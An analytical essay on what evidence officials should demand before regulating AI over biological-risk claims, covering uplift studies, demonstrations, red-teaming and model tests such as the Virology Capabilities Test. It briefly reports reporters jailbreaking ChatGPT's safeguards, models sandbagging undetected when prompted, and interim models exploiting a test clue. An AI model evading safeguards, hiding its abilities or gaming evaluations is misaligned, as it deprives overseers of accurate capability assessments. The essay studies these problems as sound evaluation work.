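# What evidence should officials require before regulating on claims that AI raises biological risk?

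## What does a claim about AI and biological risk say, and what would count as evidence for it?

Large language models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are computer programs that learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to answer questions, write and hold conversations. That text includes a great deal of biology, which makes the models useful to students and medical researchers. For the same reason, some scientists, AI companies and campaigners warn that the models could help somebody carry out a biological attack, meaning the deliberate release of an agent that harms people, animals or the environment. Governments have written this warning into policy (a 2023 US executive order was an early example), and AI companies test new models for dangerous biological abilities. Other researchers think the warning goes further than the evidence supports. Officials need to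 know exactly what the warning is before they can decide who is right.

A single warning about AI and biological risk can contain several claims, as a passage in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows. The more than 100 independent experts who wrote the report to help policymakers write that general-purpose AI systems can provide information about developing biological and chemical weapons, including expert-level laboratory instructions. They add that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models might help novices, and that it remains hard to tell how far material barriers still hold novices back.

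There are four separate claims in play here:

- A model knows something dangerous (the knowledge claim).
- It tells users, who ask in their own words and with whatever safeguards the company has put in place (the disclosure claim).
- Users thereby do better at a harmful task than they would have done with a search engine (the uplift claim).
- More attacks follow, or worse ones (the harm claim).

People often infer harm from a model's knowledge in a single sentence, though any step in that inference can fail. The international experts are more careful. They state without qualification that models have the knowledge and disclose it, say that developers could not rule out uplift, and leave open whether harm would follow.

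A model can have knowledge and disclose it without providing uplift, as a study of car choice shows. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 90 people to imagine running a delivery business and to pick, from pairs of sport utility vehicles, the one with more cargo space for its length. Some used a search tool that ran on a language model, and the rest used an ordinary search engine. On the routine pairs, the model had the measurements and supplied them, usually in reply to a single query, and its users chose correctly 95.3% of the time. The search-engine users chose correctly 92.3% of the time without the model, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

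The model did save time, since its users took 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for the others. Whether it provided uplift therefore depends on whether we measure accuracy or speed, and a claim of uplift means little unless it specifies the measure. On one further pair, which the researchers picked because the model tended to get it wrong, only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of the others. Today's models are far better, but being able to answer a question is still different from improving on a search engine.

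A trial of health advice shows that a language model can score almost perfectly on its own without helping the people who use it. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), three models given ten medical scenarios directly named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. When members of the public discussed the same scenarios with the same models, a relevant condition came up in between 66% and 73% of conversations. Participants then listed one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than a control group that mostly relied on web searches and their own knowledge. The participants were ordinary people acting out a scenario with models that are now old, so the figures do not carry over to a determined attacker.

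### The basic terms

Uplift means how much better people do at a task with an AI model than they would have done without it. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, express it as a ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

A U of 1 means that the model adds nothing, and a U of 5 means that people succeed five times as often with it. If nobody can do the task unaided, the ratio becomes infinite, and the researchers treat that as a flag for the highest level of scrutiny. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 1 success in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000 gives the same U as a rise from 10% to 50%. A small study can also produce an infinite ratio by chance. If the true success rate without AI were one in ten, a comparison group of ten people would still have no successes about a third of the time.

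Organisations define "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), the research institute RAND counts any increase in human performance from AI access, while the UK government's AI safety institute associates the word with bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI, when it uses the word, has used it for changes between one version of a model and the next. An official who reads "uplift" in a company document should therefore check that the study involved people. The word also suggests that the effect must be positive, but the health trial shows that it need not be.

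"Without AI" needs a definition too. Most serious studies use an internet-only baseline, meaning a comparison group that may search the web but not use a language model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run for the research group Active Site with 153 people. The comparison group could use Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, and could read discussion forums but not post on them. The organisers blocked language models on the laptops and the network. The other group could use the same websites plus the models, so any difference between the groups measures what the models added to the web.

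That trial took place in a wet lab, a laboratory where people handle biological material rather than work on paper or a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift figures from written tests with those from wet-lab work, since the two measure different abilities.

A novice is a person with little or no laboratory training, and an expert is one with advanced training in the relevant biology. In practice, studies apply these labels loosely. The novices in Hong and colleagues' study were mostly undergraduates, and half of the participants came from biological subjects, though few had much practical experience. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a study of computer and written tasks, relied on participants to report their own backgrounds. It had 10 participants from fields such as philosophy and English and 47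 with science or engineering backgrounds who could program. A finding about "novices" may therefore describe a biology student, a philosopher or a programmer, who would each have trouble with different steps.

An end-to-end result covers a whole chain of tasks rather than one task in it. Within a single study, the two kinds of result can point in opposite directions. In the Active Site trial, 5.2% of the people with AI completed the core sequence of laboratory tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet only. On one task within that sequence, the figures were 68.8% and 55.3%. Neither difference reached the usual threshold of statistical significance, but someone's impression of the study could depend on which pair of figures they heard. Even an end-to-end result may cover only part of what an attack requires. This trial modelled a stretch of laboratory work, and an attack would involve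 much more.

### Two tests: substitution and blocker

*Propaganda or Science* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn, checks the biological citations in a policy paper on open-source AI models, whose developers publish the trained model so that anyone can run and alter it. The essay argues that anyone who wants to restrict such models on biological grounds should show two things.

The substitution test is whether the help is unavailable elsewhere. 1a3orn argues that there is no point in stopping a model from explaining gunpowder if an encyclopedia, a textbook or even a novel will explain it. The blocker test is whether lack of knowledge is what stops attackers. The main obstacle to building an atomic bomb is probably access to refined uranium, so governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks. Within the four claims, the substitution test applies to the step from disclosure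 to uplift, and the blocker test applies to the step from uplift to harm.

Both tests are sound as minimum demands, but neither gives a clear yes or no. The substitution test depends on a qualifier in the original, that another source must do the job "with only a little inconvenience". A commenter on *Propaganda or Science* gave the example of building a web application. The instructions are all online and a patient person could learn them in some hours, but asking a chatbot is much easier. Information can be public and still be out of reach for most people who want it. It is more useful to ask how much time and skill the substitute requires and how much error it introduces, which an internet-only baseline can measure.

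On the blocker test, 1a3orn reasons that if something other than knowledge makes up 99.9% of the difficulty, a model can remove only the remaining 0.1%. That holds if difficulties add up like hours of labour, but not if they are obstacles that an attacker must overcome one after another. Suppose that one attacker in a hundred overcomes the knowledge obstacle, and one in a hundred of those overcomes the rest. A model that got every attacker past the knowledge obstacle would raise the number of successes a hundredfold, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, even if the other obstacles stayed the same.

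People disagree about the main barrier to biological misuse. One commenter on *Propaganda or Science*, who has a degree in molecular biology, assumed that most of the barriers are practical rather than theoretical. Know-how that people pick up by practice and cannot easily get from a text is usually called "tacit knowledge". In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and their colleagues at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio disagree with the commenter's view. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on attackers' inexperience.

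The Active Site trial does not show whether good instructions from AI would have been enough to overcome the practical barriers. People with AI did no better on the whole sequence, but Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the models had often given wrong advice. They also found that the accuracy of such advice had risen by 2026.

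### Kinds of evidence

Officials who hear claims of this sort will meet five kinds of support for them:

- Argument: reasoning from what models can do and what attackers would need.
- Demonstration: somebody gets a model to give a certain kind of help, with no comparison group, as in the exercises with students in 2023.
- Model test: a set of questions or computer tasks for the model itself, which developers also call an evaluation or a benchmark.
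- Controlled trial: researchers assign people at random to have AI access or not, and compare their results.
- Incident: a record of real use or of a real attempt.

Only the controlled trial measures uplift directly. A model test provides evidence about the knowledge claim, and a demonstration provides evidence mostly about disclosure. An incident shows that people are trying, which no experiment can show, but it usually doesn't show what they would have managed without the model. For example, Gounder (2026) writes in *Anthropic report* that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published five cases in which scientists had used its Claude models for worrying biological research.

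Nobody can stage an attack to test the harm claim, so the last step in supporting it always needs some argument. In *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024) therefore ask for a sound threat model, a specific account of how AI would lead to harm, and a robust way of testing it. Based on the studies available in 2024, they judged both immature.

### What an evidence standard has to settle

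Regulation can take many forms. A law may only require a company to report which tests it ran. It may require the tests themselves, or make developers liable for catastrophes and require them to insure against the cost. It may forbid developers to publish certain models, or ban the models outright.

Disagreements about evidence are often disagreements about which policy and which generation of models are under discussion. 1a3orn's essay *Propaganda or Science* described the 2023 policy paper as a case for banning powerful open-source models. Commenters replied that the paper recommended no ban on existing models, and quoted a footnote in which its writers declined to call those models too risky. Others pointed to a related paper that proposed liability and compulsory insurance. 1a3orn conceded that the essay should have paid more attention to the difference between current and future models,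 but answered that the paper's factual claims extended indefinitely into the future while its policies were to start soon. Neither side could judge whether the evidence was good enough without first specifying the policy and the generation of models.

An evidence standard sets how much proof a measure needs and who must supply it. Criminal courts, for example, require the prosecution to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

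Even specialists in trial design disagree about how much evidence to require. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers claim a new effect of AI only if chance alone would produce so strong a result less than once in 200 studies, because false positives in a young field set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues keep the conventional threshold of once in 20 and worry more about false negatives, because missing a model that makes an attacker capable of causing a catastrophe does more harm than a false alarm. They want studies large enough to detect a dangerous effect 95% of the time if it exists. They also object when developers treat "no significant difference" as proof of safety. In their view, a study supports a claim of safety only if it shows that any effect is below a limit the researchers set in advance.

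Who has to prove their case can matter more than how much proof is required, because it determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. 1a3orn's two tests put the burden on those who want restrictions, so the default is release. The developers who took the burden on themselves in 2025 defaulted to caution, adding safeguards because they could not rule out a danger.

In either case, the developers hold much of the evidence. 1a3orn complained that Anthropic's early warnings rested on data that nobody outside the company could see. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard under which developers would state what result would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and would show sensitive details to an independent body that publicly vouches for them. A SecureBio employee, commenting on *Propaganda or Science*, pointed out that some of the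 most persuasive evidence would be dangerous to publish, and added that people who rely on such evidence are still wrong if they have misread it. 1a3orn accepted this, but replied that an organisation asking for laws based on secret information should make its published reasoning easy to check and possible to refute, and should pay trusted critics to work through the question with it.

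## What can a demonstration without a comparison group show?

### What officials saw in 2023

In April 2023, Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, went to a building next to the White House to brief officials on how AI might help people make dangerous viruses. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), the small black box he brought held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have started a pandemic if assembled correctly, and a chatbot had given him the recipe. Bloomberg's podcast episode *The Threat of AI-Made Bioweapons* adds that the visit alarmed the officials.

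A later account differs on who used the chatbot. The New York Times' *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons*, published in April 2026, reports that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked ChatGPT for help and received accurate instructions. Esvelt put the unassembled pieces into the tubes, and a colleague took them to the meeting.

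It matters that Esvelt asked the questions. He had warned about the dangers of synthetic biology for years, knew what to ask, could tell a right answer from a wrong one, and could probably have filled the same tubes without ChatGPT. The box showed that a chatbot would give an expert accurate instructions and that an expert could obtain the ingredients, which would have been just as easy to get without ChatGPT. So the box was good evidence that the model had dangerous knowledge and would disclose it, but it couldn't show that anybody did better with the model than without it.

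Two months later, Esvelt and his colleagues published *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha et al., 2023), which describes one hour of an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future. ("Dual-use" biotechnology can serve good or harmful ends.) Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and anyone with graduate-level training in the sciences sat out. Each group had one computer with a range of chatbots, including GPT-4, which they could ask up to 25 questions. Their task was to get the chatbots to walk them through planning a pandemic. Each group then reported what it had found and how hard it had been to get answers, and the paper is based on those reports.

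In the methods section, the researchers called their work a qualitative classroom exercise and said that they had not registered a plan in advance, repeated their prompts systematically or kept detailed records. They published because they found the results concerning. Their conclusion in the abstract is much bolder. They wrote that once scientists have credibly identified suitable agents, language models will make the means of causing a pandemic widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training.

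The exercise had no group that worked with a search engine alone. The students could also search the web on their own devices while the chatbots answered, so nobody can tell which discoveries came from the chatbots. They had heard experts discuss biological risk earlier in the course, which must have helped them decide what to ask.

Three search-only groups would have been easy to add, but they could have provided only weak evidence that the chatbots helped. The most lopsided result possible would have been for all three chatbot groups to reach some agreed goal and all three search-only groups to fail. If three of the six groups were going to succeed whatever tools they had, random assignment would still produce that result one time in 20, which only just meets the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

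Over six months, biosecurity experts spent more than 150 hours red-teaming Anthropic's model, which means deliberately trying to get harmful behaviour out of it. They used a special interface without the monitoring that covered the public version. Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) gives the company's conclusions but withholds the details as highly sensitive. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up a bad actor's work compared with internet access alone. It judged that this effect was probably small at the time but growing fast, and worried that it could become a real danger within two to three years.

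Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had given the same message to a Senate subcommittee the day before. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he said that some steps towards biological harm require knowledge that people cannot find on Google or in textbooks. He said that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and that a straightforward extrapolation suggested a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them within two to three years if developers added no safeguards. He described the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered any interested senator a fuller private briefing. Reuters' *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023) reported that senators from both parties were alarmed.

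Amodei's remark about Google addresses the substitution test, since he claimed that the help was not available elsewhere. But Anthropic still listed measuring how much models speed people up, compared with a search engine, among the experiments it wanted to run. The senators therefore heard an expert judgement about a comparison the company had not yet measured. That judgement has some value, because a specialist who knows the literature can often tell whether a fact is in it. But nobody outside the briefings could check how many steps the model had filled in, how often it had got them right, or how hard anyone had looked for the same facts online. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) reports that the company declined that November to comment further on the findings.

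The fullest public description of this kind of testing came from Casagrande, whose firm, Gryphon Scientific, had done the red-teaming for Anthropic. In December 2023 he submitted *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) to a Senate forum on AI risk. He explained that his team had written several dozen questions about critical gaps in an attacker's knowledge, covering the whole route to a weapon. Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the team asked each question at least ten times. The models answered almost all the questions accurately at least sometimes, and some critical ones nearly always.

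In practice, a model that sometimes gives the right answer is very different from one that nearly always does. An expert who gets ten different answers can pick out the right one, but a novice has to guess or check them against another source. If the novice checks, some of the help comes from that source and not from the model.

Casagrande's team also ran a comparison, but between models rather than people. They asked more than a dozen questions, 10,000 times, of versions that simulated how the models had performed several months or a year earlier, and found that the earlier versions did significantly worse. This was the best public support in 2023 for Amodei's extrapolation, because it showed a trend, while the other evidence covered only a single point in time. Casagrande thought the timing had been lucky, and wrote that a year earlier his team would probably have concluded that the risk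 was low.

He also acknowledged that the red-teaming alone could not show whether the knowledge was enough to enable an attack, or whether a model was a better source of it than a search engine or even a library. His only comparison of people with and without a model was a preliminary result from a small planning study at RAND. He called it "a major shortcoming" that nobody had yet done a sufficiently large comparison.

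Officials had fewer independent sources for these warnings than it may have seemed. Esvelt prepared the box and helped run the class. Casagrande carried the box, and his firm did the testing behind both Anthropic's post and his own statement. Amodei's testimony summarised six months of work with biosecurity experts over the same period. What might be counted as five separate warnings that year came from two small groups of people who worked together. They may well have been right, but their agreement adds little evidence that they were.

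### An audit of the citations

While the Senate was hearing these warnings, the same material was appearing in policy papers. 1a3orn checked one of them, from the Center for the Governance of AI, in *Propaganda or Science*. The paper's citations about biological risk were background material, statements from AI companies, and scientific papers.

Most of the background material was about something else. Two of the papers described systems that used a language model to plan chemistry, but human experts had built much of their expertise into the systems, in one case as 17 specialised tools. 1a3orn doubted that a person who could set up such tools would need the model. The company statements included Amodei's testimony and Anthropic's post. 1a3orn asked whether Anthropic's experts had also spent 150 hours looking for the same knowledge on the internet, and could find no answer. 1a3orn counted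 these statements as "more than zero evidence", but not as a sound basis for policy.

That left two scientific papers. One was an overview with no experiments, whose author called the risks "still largely speculative" and left open how much better models were than search engines at teaching this material. The other was the MIT classroom exercise, which lasted one hour. The policy paper cited the exercise twice. It also cited the overview and a statement from a biosecurity meeting, both of which cited the exercise, so the four references relied largely on the same evidence.

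1a3orn also examined a follow-up by mostly the same researchers, who held a hackathon for people with college or graduate-level knowledge of biology. Participants put openly malicious questions to two versions of an open-source model, one of which the researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. The researchers scored the answers against a checklist of the information an attacker would need. The study again had no search-only group. The researchers had compiled the checklist from online resources and scientific publications, which shows that experts could find the information without the model, but the study could not show whether other people could do so too.

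One of the hackathon researchers replied in the comments on *Propaganda or Science* that the team had discussed including a comparison group that used only Google, but had decided against it. The researcher agreed that, without this group, the paper did not show that current open-source models significantly increased the risk from non-experts, but stood by its main point about more capable future models. The researcher considered it beside the point that the facts are already public, because a model is useful as a cheap expert tutor. The researcher also asked sceptics whether they would bet that language models would have almost no effect on biological research over the next three to ten years and, if not, why misuse should be different.

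That argument is reasonable, and it would be just as reasonable without the hackathon. The researcher came close to saying so, explaining that the exercise partly served to make the point clearer to policymakers than a bare statement from experts would have.

1a3orn suspected something worse than poor design, because a single funder, Open Philanthropy, had supported many of the organisations involved. 1a3orn suggests that it either meant to fund real tests and got studies without control groups, or wanted citations to support a policy it already favoured. The pattern of grants doesn't show which is true. The stronger criticism, which doesn't depend on anyone's motives, is that nothing in this chain of citations, except perhaps Anthropic's unseen data, could have led anyone to conclude that open-source models were safe. A study that would have reached the same conclusion either way is very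 little evidence about whether the models are safe.

Many readers accepted the criticism of the studies but rejected the conclusion 1a3orn drew from it. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* (freedomandutility, 2023), Chris Leong agreed that a control group is vital to good science but made three points in defence of acting without one.

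Leong made the familiar point that small obstacles put people off even when information is public. But nobody timed similar students working without the chatbots, so officials can't tell how much time the chatbots saved.

Leong also thought that the evidence, though weak, justified temporary regulation while researchers built better tests. Another participant objected that regulations rarely turn out to be temporary, since regulators dislike risk and many campaigners wanted the limits to become stricter over time. Leong answered that a rule could have a time limit or a fixed review date, but also expected the better tests to confirm the danger. A review date makes weak evidence easier to accept, but it only helps if someone funds and finishes the missing study before then, because otherwise officials will review the rule with the same evidence they had when they made it.

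Leong's main complaint was that the researchers had not set out their limitations and suggested a follow-up with a control group, not that they had left one out. Leong's reasoning was that people can forgive a lot in a new field if researchers are open about it. Soice and colleagues partly meet this condition. They say that the exercise was not rigorous, but only near the end, and they do not mention that it lacked a comparison. The people who cited the paper repeated its conclusion without the caveat. A limitation is more likely to reach officials if it is in the abstract.

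In the same discussion, Ulrik Horn thought it fair to make strong statements about a possible danger before anyone has had time to study it, as long as people go back and check the assumptions once policymakers start to listen. Policymakers were listening by the end of 2023. President Biden had signed an executive order on AI that October, and two days later Vice President Kamala Harris warned of "AI-formulated bioweapons", according to Semafor.

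### How far a demonstration should move an official

Some of the disagreement was about the word "evidence". One participant in the debate over 1a3orn's essay wrote that the criticised research provided no evidence that language models increase the risk. Another replied with the definition that statisticians use: something is evidence for a claim if we are more likely to see it when the claim is true than when it is false. By that definition almost any successful demonstration counts, and Bayes' theorem shows how much it counts:

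odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model gives novices real uplift, then sees a successful demonstration like the one with the box. Suppose also that such a demonstration would succeed 95% of the time if the uplift were real. If it were not, the demonstration would still succeed 80% of the time, because much of the information is online and the model was trained on it. (These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them.) The likelihood ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.2. A 20% chance is the same as odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by the ratio gives about 0.30, so the official's estimate should rise by three percentage points, to 23%.

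The same method works for other things that the official might see:

| What the official sees | Chance if uplift is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | A 20% belief becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One demonstration, which succeeds | 95% | 80% | 1.2 | 23% |
| One demonstration, which fails | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 6% |
| At least one success in three attempts | 99.99% | 99.2% | 1.01 | 20% |
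| People with the model succeed and people with only a search engine fail | 60% | 10% | 6 | 60% |

A failure would have been far more informative to the official than a success. If a skilled demonstrator tried to get dangerous help from a model and couldn't, the official's estimate should fall from 20% to 6%. But officials mostly see the attempts that worked and seldom learn how many failed. If the demonstrator tries three times and shows only a success, that success is almost no evidence, because at least one attempt was nearly certain to work whether or not the model raises biological risk. Officials can partly correct for this by asking how many attempts the demonstrator made, or by having the demonstrator say beforehand what would count as a failure.

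Further demonstrations don't help much either. Five truly independent ones would together raise the official's estimate from 20% to about 37%. But in practice they all succeed because the model can repeat what is in the literature. Once the official knows that, they would expect a second demonstration to succeed too, so it adds little evidence.

Most of the disagreement is about the 80%, the chance that a model without real uplift would still pass the demonstration. Someone who puts that chance at only 30% should raise their estimate that the model gives real uplift from 20% to 44%. A high figure seems right for the classroom exercise, since the students had search engines and 1a3orn found most of the alarming material with a handful of Google searches. A much lower figure could be right for Anthropic's testing. If specialists really did see the model supply knowledge that is in no textbook,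 that would be hard to explain without some uplift. The senators who accepted a private briefing may have had good reason to be more worried than the public, who had only Amodei's word for it.

Nothing here shows that 20% is the right starting point. The hackathon researcher argues that a technology useful for biology in general will also be useful for misusing it, which is a reason to start higher. An official persuaded by that argument may end up very worried, but little of that worry will come from the demonstration.

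### What a demonstration can disprove

A demonstration is much stronger evidence when the question is whether a model can do something. If a company says that its model cannot give accurate expert-level help with some dangerous step, or that its safeguards always prevent this, a single genuine transcript of the model giving such help disproves the claim. No comparison group is needed, because the claim is about the model and not about its users.

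Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a certain ability. A skilled tester will bring out the ability 90% of the time if the model has it, and will seem to succeed 2% of the time if it doesn't, perhaps by misjudging a wrong answer. The likelihood ratio is 45 (90% divided by 2%), so a successful demonstration raises the official's estimate from 20% to 92%.

For that 2% to be realistic, somebody competent has to check that the answer is correct, and the knowledge has to come from the model rather than from the person asking. Experts can easily supply the knowledge themselves without noticing, because a well-informed question often contains much of the answer. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist whom an AI company hired to test a model before release, told The New York Times that it was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". If so, the content did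 not come only from his own knowledge.

Relman's account was part of a larger set of demonstrations. Experts who had tested models, several of them for AI companies, gave the newspaper more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots described how to obtain, make or use biological weapons. Some came from publicly available models. The newspaper's reporters then used a well-known kind of trick to get round ChatGPT's safeguards. These transcripts are good evidence against the claim that the safeguards of the time were reliable. They do not show how often the safeguards failed, since a dozen conversations could come from a dozen attempts or from thousands.

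Transcripts also go out of date. A Google spokesperson said that the company's newest models would no longer answer the more serious requests. Esvelt, who supplied several of the transcripts, sees this as a reason to collect them, because companies cannot fix problems that no expert has pointed out. For that purpose, a transcript is as useful as a bug report, and companies can act on it without a control group.

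The argument over uplift has changed little since 2023. Google's spokesperson said its biologists had found the information in Esvelt's chats to be publicly available and not harmful, which again applies the substitution test. Anthropic's Alexandra Sanderford said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible-sounding text and what a person would need in order to act, which is close to the blocker test. Both replies could be correct, though both companies have a reason to give them. The transcripts can't settle the argument, because they show what the model provided but not what someone could have done without it.

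The New York Times showed the transcripts to seven outside experts in virology and biosecurity, which the demonstrators of 2023 had not done publicly. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security found some of the suggestions creative and realistic. Jens Kuhn, a bioweapons expert, thought the logistical details could help skilled biologists. The virologist Gustavo Palacios doubted that an amateur could do the laboratory work, though he too worried about experienced people. Independent reviewers make it less likely that the demonstrator has misjudged an answer, but they still have to imagine what the same person would have managed without the chatbot. A better test would give reviewers two unlabelled files, one from a chatbot and one that a similar person had compiled from web searches in the same amount of time, and ask which was more dangerous.

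Conversations with ordinary users are another kind of evidence. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian report on an investigation by *The Wall Street Journal*, says that hundreds of users around the world had asked chatbots about dangerous biology, and that in several cases the models had given detailed instructions. This is in one way more worrying than a staged test, because it suggests that people ask these questions without being hired to. But a user's motive can't be inferred from a question, and these conversations also lack a comparison group.

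In SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, Jasper Götting ranks the evidence on AI and biological risk in four tiers, from theoretical arguments through model tests and real-world uplift studies to actual incidents. He considered putting demonstrations between the arguments and the tests, but decided they were "not a proper tier". He thinks they can prove that an ability exists, but are mainly useful for presenting good evidence from elsewhere in a form people can understand, and should not replace that evidence. He still counts the White House demonstration among the early, mostly theoretical efforts that he credits with being surprisingly effective, persuading security-minded people to take the risk seriously, and justifying spending on better studies.

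This concession carries some weight because Esvelt listed SecureBio among his affiliations when he published the classroom exercise. It also suggests that an official who is shown a box of test tubes or a chilling transcript could ask which study it illustrates. No such study existed in April 2023.

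## What can tests of the model alone show, and who can check them?

An official who asks for the study behind an alarming transcript will now usually receive the results of a model test. Companies can run a test in the days before a release, which is too little time for a controlled trial. Tests are also cheaper. In his essay for SecureBio, Götting estimates that building one costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, compared with millions for a trial large enough to trust. Running a finished test on another model costs a fraction of what it cost to build. SecureBio had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for about a week in April 2026. In that time it ran several sets of written questions and computer tasks, and three of its scientists questioned the models by hand for about 22 hours.

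Testers can run the same test on every model, so officials can compare companies and follow the trend, which they can't do with a collection of transcripts.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review for the research institute Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) examined the biological tests of eight AI companies. They thought SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test was the most informative of the three published tests that the companies used most. The test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. Each describes a situation, sometimes with an image, and then gives four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. Someone guessing at random would get a four-statement question right about one time in 16, and a ten-statement question about one time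 in 1,000. The questions cover methods that could be used for good or harm, but leave out overtly hazardous material.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the company's newest model that September, describes the comparison with people. PhD-level virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and the 36 experts who took the test averaged 22.1%. They could use the internet, and SecureBio gave them only questions from their own specialities. Their average is low partly because the scoring is strict. An expert who judged each of a question's six statements correctly 80% of the time would get the whole question right only about 26% of the time.

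Models now score far higher. GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% in April 2026, better than every expert who had taken the test, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had already outscored them all. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* lists a score of about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra then reached 57.8%, the highest score SecureBio had seen.

Models that anyone can download are close behind. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, compares 13 of them on the 107 questions without images in a newer version of the test. Experts scored 21.1% on those questions, Reflection's own Beam model scored 52%, and the best model scored 56.4%.

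These results partly answer the substitution test. SecureBio meant the answers to be hard to find online, and experts with a search engine mostly could not find them, so it is hard to argue that the models only repeat what anyone could look up. But SecureBio's test compares a model with an expert and, as Reflection warns in its report, does not measure how much a model improves a user's laboratory work.

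A model's score also depends on how testers count the questions it refuses, which readers may not notice. Models refuse some questions because their developers have trained them to. SecureBio left out the refused questions and got 57.8% for Astra. In its own run, OpenAI got 55.8% by counting refusals as wrong and 63.1% by counting them as right. The choice matters more on another of OpenAI's tests, which has 60 questions about know-how that people normally learn in the laboratory. Astra scored 63.3% or 90.0%, depending on how OpenAI counted refusals, and the company's warning threshold was 80%. OpenAI used the higher figure, which is the cautious choice because a model that refuses a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

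### How far to trust a score

Götting ranks model tests above theoretical argument and below controlled trials. He writes that argument alone can't convince anyone who doubts that success in a field like programming will carry over to biology. Trials are the most convincing evidence researchers can produce, but he expects safety researchers to run perhaps one a year, while companies release models much more often. An actual attack ranks highest, but officials can't wait for one, and even then investigators would struggle to show that it could not have happened without AI.

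Götting compares model tests to the laboratory experiments that drug developers run before they try a drug on patients. The comparison is good, and it also shows the tests' limits, because regulators use such experiments to decide which drugs are worth trying in people but don't approve a drug based on them alone. Götting works for an organisation that builds model tests, so he has some interest in their reputation, though he is frank about their faults.

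The most basic fault is that a test may have little to do with the real task. Ho and Berg thought one of the three common tests resembled a science quiz. Another asked models to find errors that its designers had inserted into published laboratory instructions, although an attacker could look up the correct version. The Virology Capabilities Test is more realistic, but the model still gets a clear description of the problem and a list of possible answers. A novice in a laboratory would have to notice that something had gone wrong, describe it well enough to get a useful reply, and carry out the advice. In the health trial by Bean and colleagues, much of the models' knowledge was lost in conversation with ordinary people.

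Some faults make scores too low. A model may do much better with web search, extra training or more attempts than in a standard run, so OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound on what Astra can do. Testers call bringing out a model's full ability "elicitation", and a test with too little of it underestimates the danger. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which researchers call "sandbagging". When OpenAI pushed Astra to underperform without being caught, the company's monitoring failed to catch it doing so. OpenAI could therefore miss sandbagging if it happened, though this result doesn't show that Astra sandbags when nobody asks it to.

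Other faults make scores too high. If the questions and answers end up in a model's training data, the model may have memorized them. The test itself can also give away clues. OpenAI has retired a test in which the model had to find the protein designs that worked, without being told how many there were. Some interim versions of Astra worked out that there was only one, because a setting in the test's software had "single_true" in its name.

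Tests also become less informative as models improve. Ho and Berg found in June 2025 that models had nearly reached the top of most published biology tests, with the Virology Capabilities Test as an exception. The best models still get about four in ten of its questions wrong, but they already score well above OpenAI's warning threshold of 31%, which is roughly the score of an expert in the top fifth. A further rise from 58% to 70% would show that models were still improving, but an official couldn't tell from it whether they had become dangerous.

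### Why a failure tells officials more than a pass

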